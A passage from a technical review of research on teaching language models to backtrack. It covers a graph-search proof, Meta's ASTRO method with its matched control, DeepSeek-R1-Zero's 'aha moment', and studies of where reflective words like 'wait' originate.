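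A second result from Beresnev and colleagues suggests that training works better when the examples contain the model's own failures. On small Sudoku puzzles, a model that went through the rounds of exploration and training solved 81% to 82%, depending on how it explored. A fresh copy that trained once on the finished collection of examples solved 69% to 74%, and one that trained only on correct paths solved 65%. This difference can't arise in Wei and Kim's graph, because all models fail at the same leaves.

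SFT on another model's reasoning does not always produce reliable retreats either. *BODHI* (2026) measured how often models stepped back at 2,500 dead ends in mazes. The probability was 6.5% for a distilled version of SmolLM3-3B and 16.9% for a version trained with RL. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.7% and 15.4%. The distilled models may have stepped back so rarely because the distillation texts contained few retreats of this kind. But even with RL, both models were far from the certain retreat that the theorem gives.

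### Keeping a record outside the model

Wei and Kim also consider a search agent, a program that records every edge the model has crossed and stops it from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction. With this agent, the SFT model's search time falls from exponential to $\Theta(WKL)$, while the RL model's stays at $\Theta(WK)$.

In the graph with 15 branches, each branch has 91 edges, allowing at most 182 moves. The agent also stops the model from re-entering a failed branch, which cuts the average number of wrong branches from 14 to 7. The SFT model therefore needs at most about 1,300 moves on average, not counting those the agent rejects, while the RL model needs 465. Nearly all of the SFT model's disadvantage disappears without further training, because it no longer has to choose the way back by itself. A developer who can run such an agent has much less reason to teach the model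 to retreat. However, the agent has to detect when the model has returned to an earlier state, which is easy in a graph but hard in a written proof.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof assumes that the model has no information about which leaf is the target. With that information, it could learn to get there in 31 steps without backtracking. This assumption is a fair simplification for problems whose statement gives no hint of the right approach. When a model can often give the right step immediately, as on Arc-1D, shortest paths may be better training data.

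The model also has no memory beyond the last edge, so the direction it faces is its only sign that a branch has failed. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result without this restriction. Their small transformer takes the whole history of its search through a tree as input. One part tracks the moves it has tried, and another moves it back up after a wrong leaf. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, with no length penalty, and an illegal or repeated move ends the attempt. RL on trees one level deep and then two levels deep is enough for the model to search deeper trees. If it trains only on one-level trees, its success rate falls exponentially with depth.

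Because Wei and Kim's model has a single layer with separate parameters for every state, training on forward moves can't affect backward ones. In a real language model, all states share parameters. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) reports that SFT lowered the frequency of backtracking from 24.2 to 14.4, even though the model's answers grew longer. RL left the overall frequency nearly unchanged and shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve. Neither result matches the proof, in which SFT on shortest paths doesn't change the model's tendency to back out of dead ends and RL strengthens it. Wei and Kim did run RL on a one-layer transformer, which ended up taking slightly fewer than $4WK$ steps, but it started from the same pretrained probabilities as the simple model.

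Another simplification is signed gradient flow, in which every parameter changes at the same speed and only the direction depends on the gradient. The model then learns what to do in a state it visits once in a thousand attempts as fast as in one it visits every time, whereas with ordinary gradients it learns more slowly in rare states. The simplification probably affects the speed of training more than the outcome, since the simulation with PPO also reached $4WK$. In another simulation, with an ordinary policy gradient and branches of unequal length, the search time converged to four times the total number of links, which is the corresponding value for that graph.

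The assumption of exact pretraining matters more, because it means the model already gives every legal move a fair chance before RL begins. RL therefore has a search prior to amplify, and the proof doesn't show that RL can create backtracking from nothing. Wei and Kim say their result agrees with the gains that Qin and colleagues' backtracking model made under RL, but that model had already learned to backtrack from search traces.

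They also keep the choice at the fork uniform throughout training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, another theoretical study on graphs, finds that policy-gradient training reduces the diversity of a model's outputs. On Countdown, Zhou and Li traced most of this reduction to the first operation, which corresponds to choosing a branch. A model that always returns to the fork but keeps choosing the same few branches may never find the target.

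The largest simplification is that the model never has to detect dead ends, because the only legal move at a wrong leaf is back, and the attempt ends at the right one. If the RL model instead turned back by mistake 5% of the time at each of the 30 choices on the way to a leaf, it would reach the target on only 21% of its visits to the right branch, and the average search would take about 2,200 steps instead of 900. That 21% is $0.95^{2K}$, so with any fixed rate of such mistakes, the search time would again grow exponentially with the length of the branches.

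Other theoretical work puts more weight on deciding when and how far to backtrack. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, propose a learner that must return to the latest point from which a solution is still possible, so going back too far also counts as a mistake. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies backtracking with a checker that is sometimes wrong, and notes that an earlier method needed several ad hoc settings to decide when and how often to go back.

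## ASTRO: search trees rewritten as mathematical reasoning for Llama

A model solving a competition problem has to judge for itself whether an approach has failed, unlike the model in Wei and Kim's proof. ASTRO (Autoregressive Search-Taught Reasoner), which Kim and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington published in July 2025, applies search traces to such problems. A language model proposes the steps of a search tree, and parts of the tree become written solutions that express doubt and return to earlier steps. A Llama model trains on these solutions before RL. The study also trains a control model on solutions from the same trees without the doubt and backtracking, which makes it an unusually direct test of what backtracking adds in mathematics.

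### Solutions that leave out the search

The idea was a few months older. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, January 2025) argued that published texts on hard mathematics leave out the false starts, as Gandhi and colleagues had argued about training data in general. Its example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that turns around one point after another. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that don't work on this problem. The solution is easy to find on the web, but accounts of how the standard tools fail are rare.

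Xiang and colleagues call the missing exploration Meta Chain-of-Thought. To produce it artificially, they proposed running a search algorithm over a language model's reasoning steps, writing the search out as one text, fine-tuning on such texts and then applying RL. They tried the search on only one problem, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved in 8 of 128 attempts. Building one search tree took up to 20 million tokens, half an hour and about $100. The search also backtracked far too often, sometimes from steps that had led to the right answer in every test completion. A second algorithm, which always continues from the most promising partial solution, backtracked less often and mostly around a few key steps.

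### Why Llama 3

Most open reproductions of reasoning models either trained on text from existing reasoning models or ran RL on models that already reflected, such as Qwen. If a model already reflects, it is hard to tell what a warm-up on backtracking contributes. Kim and colleagues add that some of these models improve even when the RL rewards are noisy or wrong. They chose Llama 3 because it did not already reflect and does not improve with such rewards.

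A prompting experiment by Xiang and colleagues supports this choice. Under ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B and the other models they tested acknowledged a mistake in fewer than 0.5% of their solutions to MATH problems. A prompt demanding reflection and verification raised the rate for Llama 3.1 70B to 25.67% but did not consistently improve accuracy. Answers in which the models corrected themselves were more likely to be wrong, perhaps partly because models correct themselves more often on hard problems.

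Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned through SFT and training on pairs of better and worse answers. They generated the training texts with the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had also been through RL.

### Growing a tree of partial solutions

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial solutions and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. In ASTRO, a state $S_t$ consists of the problem and the steps written so far, and an action $a_i$ is a possible next step. Each iteration starts at the problem and moves down the tree, choosing at every state the step with the highest value of

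$$Q(S_t,a_i) + c\,\Pi(a_i \mid S_t)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(S_t)}}{1+N(S_t,a_i)}.$$

This rule is called PUCT, and Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made it well known. $Q$ is the estimated quality of the step, $\Pi$ is the probability the language model assigns to it, and $N$ is the number of visits to a state or to a step from that state. Kim and colleagues set the constant $c$ to 1.

The second term favours steps that the model gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. Suppose a state has had nine visits, and the model gives two of the possible steps a probability of 0.4 each. One has a quality of 0.75 after five visits, so its value is 0.75 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.95. The other has a quality of 0.5 after one visit, so its value is 0.5 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1.10, and the search tries it next.

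When the search reaches a state that has no continuations yet, Llama 3.3 writes eight possible next steps. It then completes the solution 16 times from each of them, and a program compares the final answers with the known correct one. These completions are called rollouts, and their average score $R$ is the first estimate of a step's quality. The program then updates the steps on the way back to the root:

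$$Q(S_t,a) = \frac{\sum_i Q(S_{t+1},a_i)\,N(S_{t+1},a_i) + R(S_{t+1})}{\sum_i N(S_{t+1},a_i) + 1}.$$

A step's quality is the average of its own rollout score and the quality of the continuations the search has since explored, weighted by visits. A correct rollout counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so if 4 of the 16 rollouts from a step succeed, its quality starts at 0.25. If one continuation then reaches a quality of 0.75 over three visits, the step's quality rises to (0.75 × 3 + 0.25)/4 = 0.625.

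With 32 iterations, eight steps per iteration and 16 rollouts per step, the search can use up to 4,096 rollouts per problem. The study built 20,721 trees, for a maximum of about 85 million rollouts. The search relies on the answer key throughout, but it runs only during data generation. The trained model writes its solution in one pass, without the search or the answer key.

### From the tree to a text

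A finished tree is far too large for one training example, so Kim and colleagues keep only a few paths from it. They collect the solutions that reach the correct answer and filter out those with doubtful reasoning. Llama 3.3 checks each solution eight times for lucky guesses, skipped calculations and missing cases, and a solution must pass all eight checks.

The program picks one of the remaining correct endings and zero, one or two endings that have different wrong answers. It follows the path to a wrong ending, returns to the last step that this path shares with the next one, and continues from there until it reaches the correct ending. Kim and colleagues call the method "procedure cloning", after earlier work on imitating an expert's intermediate computations. But the text doesn't record the search in the order it happened. As in Cai and colleagues' puzzle traces, the program already has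 a solution and adds a chosen number of detours to it.

Llama 3.3 then rewrites the steps as flowing prose, and the program inserts fixed phrases of reflection. Take the problem of finding the area of a rectangle whose perimeter is 20 and whose length is 4 more than its width. A text in ASTRO's style with one return might read:

```
Let the width be w, so the length is w + 4.
The sides add up to 20, so 2w + 4 = 20 and w = 8.
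The area is 8 × 12 = 96.
But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far? Hmm...
I'm not sure if we're solving the problem correctly so far.
Let's go back to where we set the length to w + 4.
The perimeter is 20, so 2(2w + 4) = 20 and w = 3.
The area is 3 × 7 = 21.
But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far? Hmm...
Our solution seems to be correct so far.
```

The same question comes before both verdicts. The program also inserts it, followed by a favourable verdict, between high-quality intermediate steps. The question therefore doesn't reveal the verdict, and the model has to learn to decide after asking it.

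These texts have two weaknesses as training data for finding errors. First, unlike a Countdown trace, the example doesn't explain why 96 is wrong. The program inserts the doubt because 96 is not the correct answer, so the model must learn to judge a result without a written check. Second, every wrong branch continues to a final answer, so the texts contain no examples of abandoning an approach halfway.

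### Data and cost

The problems came from the MATH training set and two subsets of NuminaMath, a public collection. One subset contains AMC and AIME problems, and the other contains problems from the forum of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for competition mathematics.

| Source | Search trees | Usable trees | Direct solutions | Solutions with backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6,912 | 6,118 | 5,838 | 6,698 |
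| AMC and AIME | 2,480 | 1,812 | 1,746 | 4,012 |
| AoPS forum | 11,329 | 6,069 | 4,706 | 13,067 |
| Total | 20,721 | 13,999 | 12,290 | 23,777 |

A tree is usable if it has at least one correct solution that passed the filter. 54% of the forum trees were usable, compared with 89% of the MATH trees, so the training set leans towards problems that Llama 3.3 could already solve. The solutions with backtracking backtrack 1.13 times on average. About 30% of all backtracks return to the beginning, and for MATH problems more than half do.

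SFT made one pass over the 36,067 solutions, which took about 40 minutes on 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or roughly 43 GPU-hours. RL then took about 10 days on 256 GPUs, or roughly 61,000 GPU-hours. Kim and colleagues don't report how much compute the tree search used.

For RL, ASTRO started from 25,104 problems, including the AIME exams from 1983 to 2023. The fine-tuned model tried each problem 64 times, and ASTRO kept the 8,680 problems that the model solved in at least 1% but less than 75% of attempts. During RL, the average output grew from 1,600–1,800 tokens to about 6,000, and the share of correct attempts rose from under 30% to over 60%.

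### Aya's walk

One of the printed solutions shows what the model could do after SFT alone. In a problem from AIME 2024, Aya walks 9 kilometres and spends $t$ minutes in a coffee shop. At $s$ kilometres per hour, the outing takes 4 hours in total, and at $s+2$ it takes 2 hours and 24 minutes. The question is how many minutes it takes at $s + \tfrac{1}{2}$. The model begins with the correct equations:

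$$\frac{9}{s} + \frac{t}{60} = 4, \qquad \frac{9}{s+2} + \frac{t}{60} = 2.4.$$

The model checks whether its solution is correct so far and rightly concludes that it is. It then subtracts one equation from the other to get $18/(s^2+2s) = 1.6$, which is also correct and would give $s = 2.5$. But it rewrites this as $9s^2 - 78s - 210 = 0$, which doesn't follow, and gets $s = 10.81$. It then checks the solution a second time and wrongly labels it correct.

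A simple check would have exposed the mistake. At 10.81 kilometres per hour, Aya would have to spend 190 minutes in the coffee shop to fill the four hours, but the whole second outing lasts only 144 minutes. The model calculates the 190 minutes, continues despite the conflict, and arrives at a total of 237.84 minutes.

After the question appears a third time, the text returns to the point where the variables were defined. The equations are now in minutes, $540/s + t = 240$ and $540/(s+2) + t = 144$, and this time they are solved correctly. The speed $s$ is 2.5 kilometres per hour and the stop lasts 24 minutes, so at 3 kilometres per hour the outing takes 180 + 24 = 204 minutes, the correct answer.

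The model corrected a real error without identifying where it was. It gives no reason for going back, and it discards the subtraction, which was correct. It may have backtracked because its result was 237.84 and AIME answers are always whole numbers. A second, independent attempt at the problem might have worked just as well.

After RL, the model backtracks more often. The average number of backtracks per solution rose from 1.1 to about 5 on AIME 2024 and from 0.8 to about 3 on MATH-500. Each training text contained at most two, so RL made the model backtrack more than the examples did, as it probably also did on Countdown.

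The model can return to earlier steps repeatedly and still reject a correct answer. In another AIME problem, it has to find a list of positive integers that add up to 30, where 9 is the most frequent number and the median is a whole number that isn't in the list. It tries 9, 9, 4 and 8, forgets to sort them before taking the median, and gets 242 as the sum of squares. It restarts and gets 242 again from the same numbers, although no training text contained the same wrong answer twice. Later it tries 5, 9, 9 and 7, which are the right numbers, and correctly calculates the sum of squares as 236, but rejects the list because it again takes the median without sorting. After two more returns, it writes the numbers as 5, 7, 9 and 9, finds the median of 8, and accepts 236.

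### The gains and the control

The table gives pass@1 in percent. The control, which Kim and colleagues call Direct, started from the same Llama 3.1 model. It trained on the same number of solutions to the same problems. These solutions came from the same search trees but contained no reflection or backtracking. It then went through RL on the same problems for the same number of steps.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
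|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| Control after SFT | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| ASTRO after SFT | 69.6 | 51.9 | 13.3 or 16.3 |
| Control after RL | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| ASTRO after RL | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

ASTRO as a whole raised scores by 16.0 points on MATH-500, 26.9 on AMC and 20.0 on AIME, according to the paper's abstract. The control, whose warm-up contained no backtracking, achieved most of these gains. Its final scores were 2.0, 3.9 and 2.9 points lower than ASTRO's, respectively, or about an eighth to a seventh of each gain. With a majority vote among eight answers, the difference shrinks to 1.0 point on AMC (68.8 against 67.8) and 1.7 on AIME (32.0 against 30.3).

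ASTRO's lead over other methods looks less impressive beside the control's results. Kim and colleagues compare ASTRO with two other methods applied to Llama 3.1. Step-KTO, which trains on feedback about individual steps, reached 76.2% on MATH-500 and 16.7% on AIME. SPOC, which trains a model to check and correct itself, reached 77.4% and 23.3%. The control beats both on all three benchmarks, though it leads Step-KTO by only half a point on AMC. Training on good solutions from a stronger model, followed by RL, was therefore enough to beat both methods.

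Kim and colleagues did not run RL on Llama 3.1 without any SFT, so their results don't show how much of the control's gain required a warm-up.

### Did backtracking give reinforcement learning a better start?

The search prior was meant to give RL something to build on. Kim and colleagues conclude that it did, since ASTRO led the control in average score throughout RL. But on two of the three benchmarks, ASTRO's lead shrank, from 3.8 points after SFT to 2.0 after RL on MATH-500, and from 6.7 to 3.9 on AMC. This may partly be because points are harder to gain at higher scores, but it isn't what one would expect if backtracking mainly helped the model learn from RL.

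On AIME, the hardest of the three benchmarks, ASTRO did overtake the control, but the size of the change depends on which of two figures for ASTRO after SFT is right. The table comparing ASTRO with the control gives 13.3%, well behind the control's 16.7%, while the main results table gives 16.3%, almost level. The introduction also gives 13.3% on AIME, but its AMC figure is 55.0%, where both tables have 51.9%. Since 13.3% is exactly 4 problems out of 30 and 55.0% is exactly 22 out of 40, these two figures may come from a single run and the others from the average of 16.

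The final differences amount to only a few problems on each benchmark. On AIME, 2.9 points is less than one problem out of 30, and on AMC, 3.9 points is about one and a half out of 40. On MATH-500, 2.0 points is ten problems out of 500, and the standard error for a score near 80% is about 1.8 points. Averaging over 16 runs makes the AIME and AMC scores less dependent on luck in a single attempt, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

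Averaging also does not remove the randomness of training. Kim and colleagues report one RL run for each model, which is understandable when a repeat takes 61,000 GPU-hours, but another pair of runs might give a different gap. The effect does have some support, since the final differences all favour ASTRO and it stayed ahead of the control's best checkpoint. The search prior most plausibly gives a small benefit, though its size is uncertain.

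ASTRO also used more computation than the control. By the end of RL, its outputs on the training problems averaged about 6,000 tokens and the control's about 2,000, so ASTRO had up to three times as much text to learn from in the same number of training steps. A vote among three control answers would take about as many tokens as one ASTRO answer, but Kim and colleagues report the control's score only for a vote among eight. That vote uses more than twice the tokens of a single ASTRO answer, and it scores higher on AMC (67.8 against 64.4) and about the same on AIME (30.3 against 30.0). ASTRO's lead may mostly disappear when both models use the same number of tokens.

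The choice of RL problems may also have favoured ASTRO. Both models trained on the 8,680 problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for ASTRO's fine-tuned model. Some of these may have been too easy or too hard for the control, which could have done better on problems chosen using its own success rates.

Across ASTRO's RL checkpoints, the average number of backtracks correlates with accuracy at 0.82 on MATH-500 and 0.85 on both AMC and AIME. Kim and colleagues take this as a strong sign that frequent backtracking helps. But later checkpoints have also had more training, and anything that grows during RL will correlate with accuracy. The number of tokens correlates about as strongly, at 0.83 to 0.86. Accuracy also rose during RL in the control, whose warm-up had no backtracking.

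The benefit of 2 to 4 points is far smaller than in Cai and colleagues' Countdown experiments, where a single backtrack per trace added 21 to 31 points. One possible reason is that ASTRO's texts teach the model to doubt its work without checking it. The control may also have learned to reflect during RL, since its outputs doubled from about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but Kim and colleagues do not report how often it backtracked.

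### The failed run on Llama 3.3

Kim and colleagues report a positive result for ASTRO on only one model. They also tried it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but after some training steps the outputs became extremely long and the scores collapsed. They mention this in a footnote and give no results.

The failure matters because Llama 3.3 generated the training texts. Some of Llama 3.1's improvement is therefore distillation from a better model, which scored 75.8% on MATH-500, 57.5% on AMC and 26.7% on AIME before this training. ASTRO's final model exceeds these scores by 6.0, 6.9 and 3.3 points, and the control exceeds them by 4.0, 3.0 and 0.4. A successful run on Llama 3.3 would have shown whether a model can improve by learning from its own search trees.

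Xiang and colleagues also had trouble with an instruction-tuned Llama. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on texts with up to seven wrong solutions followed by a correct one. The model learned to write more solutions for harder problems, averaging 2.45 for the easiest MATH problems and 5.84 for the hardest. But accuracy improved by only 2% in the best run, and ordinary SFT made the model worse. They blame the small amount of data and a mismatch between the model's earlier RL and the off-policy texts. A similar mismatch could also have destabilised Llama 3.3, although it should have been smaller because Llama 3.3 wrote its own training texts.

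### AIME as a test today

The 30% that ASTRO's final model scored on AIME was modest even in 2025 and is now very low. Vals AI has stopped adding models to its public leaderboard, *AIME*, because the best scores are too close to the maximum. In its last update, in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.13%, averaged over eight runs each on the 2024 and 2025 exams, whereas ASTRO's score covers only the 2024 exam. DeepSeek-R1, released half a year before ASTRO, has 73.96% on the same leaderboard. For the 2026 exam, LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* lists a best score of 99.2.

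The median human competitor has usually answered between 4 and 6 of the 15 questions correctly, according to Vals AI. ASTRO's 30% corresponds to 4.5 correct answers. The human and machine scores are hard to compare directly because the answers to past exams are online and some models may have seen them in training.

The leaderboard is also a reason to be cautious about ASTRO's baseline scores. It lists Llama 3.3 70B at 16.04%, while Kim and colleagues report 26.7% for the same model. The leaderboard includes the 2025 AIME and uses its own prompt, but the gap may also reflect luck, because the ASTRO paper doesn't average its baseline scores over 16 runs. Llama 3.1's 10.0% amounts to three problems, so the reported 20-point gain on AIME is less certain than it looks. The comparison between ASTRO and its control after RL doesn't have this problem.

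AIME scores can still reveal differences between training methods for models as weak as Llama 3.1, but they can't show whether a search prior would help a model that already solves nearly every AIME problem.

### Practising recovery during reinforcement learning

*Satori* (Shen, Zeng et al., 2025) used three language models instead of tree search to produce texts with reflection. One wrote solutions, the second criticised and refined them, and the third selected the best. The resulting 10,000 texts contain special markers for continuing, reflecting on earlier steps and exploring an alternative. After SFT on these texts, the 7-billion-parameter model used the format but was poor at applying reflection to new problems.

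Shen and colleagues' main innovation is to start some RL attempts from the middle of the model's earlier solutions. In ASTRO, every attempt starts from the problem, so the model practises recovery only if it makes a mistake and then doubts it. Shen and colleagues take one correct and one wrong solution, remove a random number of steps from the end of each, and let the model continue from there. They argue that most failures come from small mistakes, so restarting from the beginning wastes effort. The mistakes are also the model's own, which avoids a weakness of texts written by others. A reward bonus encourages deeper reflection.

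Shen and colleagues report that Satori outperforms the instruction-tuned model built on the same base model. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because the models differ in their training data and the whole training procedure.

Ye and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison, which Xiang and colleagues describe. They trained models on mathematical solutions with or without wrong steps inserted. A marker for going back immediately followed each wrong step, and then came the correct step. With wrong steps inserted at a rate of 50%, accuracy on hard problems rose from 78% to 94%. This gain is much larger than ASTRO's, but the models had only 124 million parameters and the problems were synthetic grade-school exercises. The models also learned to retract a single step immediately, which is easier than recognising, after a page of plausible algebra, that the approach has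 failed.

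## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and whether reinforcement learning creates backtracking

In ASTRO and Satori, the model trained on examples of backtracking before RL. DeepSeek skipped that stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, and applied RL directly to the pretrained base model. The company reported that the model learned to reflect, check its work and try alternatives. If RL can create these behaviours by itself, synthetic search traces are unnecessary for teaching them. Critics replied that the base model already reflected and that RL only made it do so more often.

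### Training without a warm-up

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token. In the prompt, DeepSeek asked the model only for a reasoning process and then an answer, each between its own tags, and did not ask it to reflect (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human solutions, which often omit reflection and checking, would restrict what the model tried.

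The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and proper use of the tags. A program checked the result against the reference answer or, for code, ran a set of tests. DeepSeek decided against a trained reward model because the model being trained tends to learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

In each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The 10,400 steps add up to about 5.3 million attempts and took about 101,000 GPU-hours. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised accuracy to 86.7%. Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give the final pass@1 as 71.0%, the figure DeepSeek first reported. Nature Asia's press summary of the version later published in *Nature* gives 77.9%.

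The answers also grew much longer. When Liu and colleagues ran both models on 500 MATH questions, correct answers averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero. Part of this growth came after DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Length and accuracy both jumped at that point.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known example of reflection comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

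$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x, \qquad a > 1.$$

The model squares the equation twice and gets $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. After some text that DeepSeek leaves out, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and squares it again.

DeepSeek calls this an aha moment for its researchers too, because they had not taught the model to rethink. However, the printed excerpt doesn't show the model correcting anything. The equation it had reached is correct and factors into $(x^2+x+1-a)(x^2-x-a) = 0$, which leads to the answer, $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. The model may have made a mistake in the omitted part, but in the visible part it only returns to the start and repeats the same first step.

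DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "however". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. Answers were about eight times as long after RL in Liu and colleagues' comparison, so if DeepSeek counted words per answer, these words may not have become more common relative to answer length. An exception is "wait", which was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000, around the time that DeepSeek raised the length limit.

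### Why DeepSeek-R1 got a warm-up

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added a warm-up on thousands of long chains of thought for DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users. DeepSeek says it did this mainly for product reasons, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging.

These chains of thought came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled its solutions and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more using those as examples. The warm-up therefore reused reasoning that RL had already produced, in a tidier form. DeepSeek cautions that the lively style mostly reflects the company's design choices and may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

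After the warm-up, R1 went through RL, a second round of SFT, and then more RL. The scores are pass@1 in percent, and CNMO is a Chinese high-school olympiad.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | CNMO 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 88.1 |
| R1 after the warm-up | 59.0 | 94.2 | 58.0 |
| R1 after its first RL stage | 74.0 | 95.9 | 73.9 |
| R1 after all stages | 79.8 | 97.3 | 78.8 |

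R1 did no better than R1-Zero on any of the three after its first RL stage, so there is no sign that the warm-up helped RL reach higher accuracy. But the comparison is confounded, because R1 was also rewarded for staying in one language, which DeepSeek found slightly reduced performance, and its whole training took only 41,000 GPU-hours.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether base models reflect before RL. They gave 500 MATH questions to six models, including V3-Base, and sampled eight answers per question at each of ten temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. They searched the answers for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false alarms. Even "check again" can appear without reflection, as in an answer that tries successive values of $k$ and plans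 to "increase k and check again". So they also had GPT-4o-mini judge each answer, and combined the two methods.

Nearly all the base models reflected when answering some questions, and V3-Base did so on a fair number. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows. Liu and colleagues counted a question if any of its eight answers contained reflection, so the result shows that the behaviour was present but not how common it was. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base.

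DeepSeek's description of its pretraining data supports the critics. V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic text. But according to *DeepSeek-R1*, some of the web pages contained a large number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and the training data included a significant volume of reasoning traces. R1-Zero was trained without the warm-up, but its base model had probably been trained on the kind of examples that a warm-up contains.

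### When reflection appears in pretraining

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI studied when reflection begins during pretraining. It tested 40 checkpoints from the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter models of OLMo-2, an open model family whose developers publish intermediate versions. The researchers built six sets of tasks from existing tests of arithmetic, code, logic and general knowledge. For each task, they took a correct chain of reasoning, altered it so that it led to a wrong answer, appended "Wait," and let the model continue.

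In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task set, the model recovered from the planted error at least once. This is a low bar, since one set has 9,070 tasks and any correct answer counts as reflection, even if the model never mentions the error. The trend is more informative, with the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute averaging 0.76 across the task sets. A 7-billion-parameter model showed reflection in several domains after 198 billion tokens, about 5% of its pretraining.

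Essential AI then varied the cue on arithmetic word problems. Let $e$ be the share of answers in which the model explicitly points out the error after "Wait,". Let $a_1$ be its accuracy when the cue is "Wait, I made a mistake", and $a_0$ the share of tasks it solves with no cue and without mentioning an error. Accuracy with "Wait," was then close to

$$e\,a_1 + (1-e)\,a_0.$$

For example, if $e = 0.4$, $a_1 = 0.7$ and $a_0 = 0.2$, the model solves 40% of the tasks. When a model detected the error, it did about as well as when the prompt indicated an error. The "Wait," cue worked better in later checkpoints partly because those checkpoints detected the error more often.

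The models did worse with their own errors, recovering at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. On one set of arithmetic problems, pretraining compute had a correlation of 0.75 with how often they pointed out an error but only 0.26 with accuracy. More pretraining made the models point out their errors more often, but it didn't make them much better at fixing them. These questions were hard by design, because every checkpoint of the same size had already failed them.

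In most of these tests the researchers supplied the word "Wait", so the results are weak evidence of how often a pretrained model starts to reflect unprompted.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted how often 120 models and checkpoints wrote "wait" unprompted when given MATH-500 problems. In OLMo-3, the successor of OLMo-2, the word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining. It appeared 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens after mid-training, a later stage on more selected data that included reasoning traces. So a model may be able to use a "wait" in its prompt long before it tends to write one.

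RL rarely introduced the word "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 RL runs without a warm-up, starting from base models that hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" still appeared fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other openers such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not take its place. These models may still have changed course without announcing it, but large gains from RL don't depend on the usual words of reflection.

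The exception started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, or about 126 times in the same amount of text, mostly at the start of a self-correction. Even here, RL could build on a word the base model already used, though very rarely. R1-Zero may be similar, because "wait" was nearly absent early in its training and Liu and colleagues had found the word in V3-Base's answers.

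When a base model already used the word, the effect of RL depended on the training recipe. The OLMo-3 developers' RL raised the word's rate from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues' version of GRPO, which had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, produced no such increase. A model that had learned the word through SFT stopped using it after this training.

### Whether RL adds solutions or makes them likelier

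More broadly, researchers disagree about whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model could not. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL teaches new ways to solve problems, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model even when both get hundreds of attempts at each one.

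They compared Qwen2.5 base models and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that had been through RL on mathematics without a warm-up. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. The share of problems that the RL models could solve at least once in many attempts also tended to shrink as training went on.

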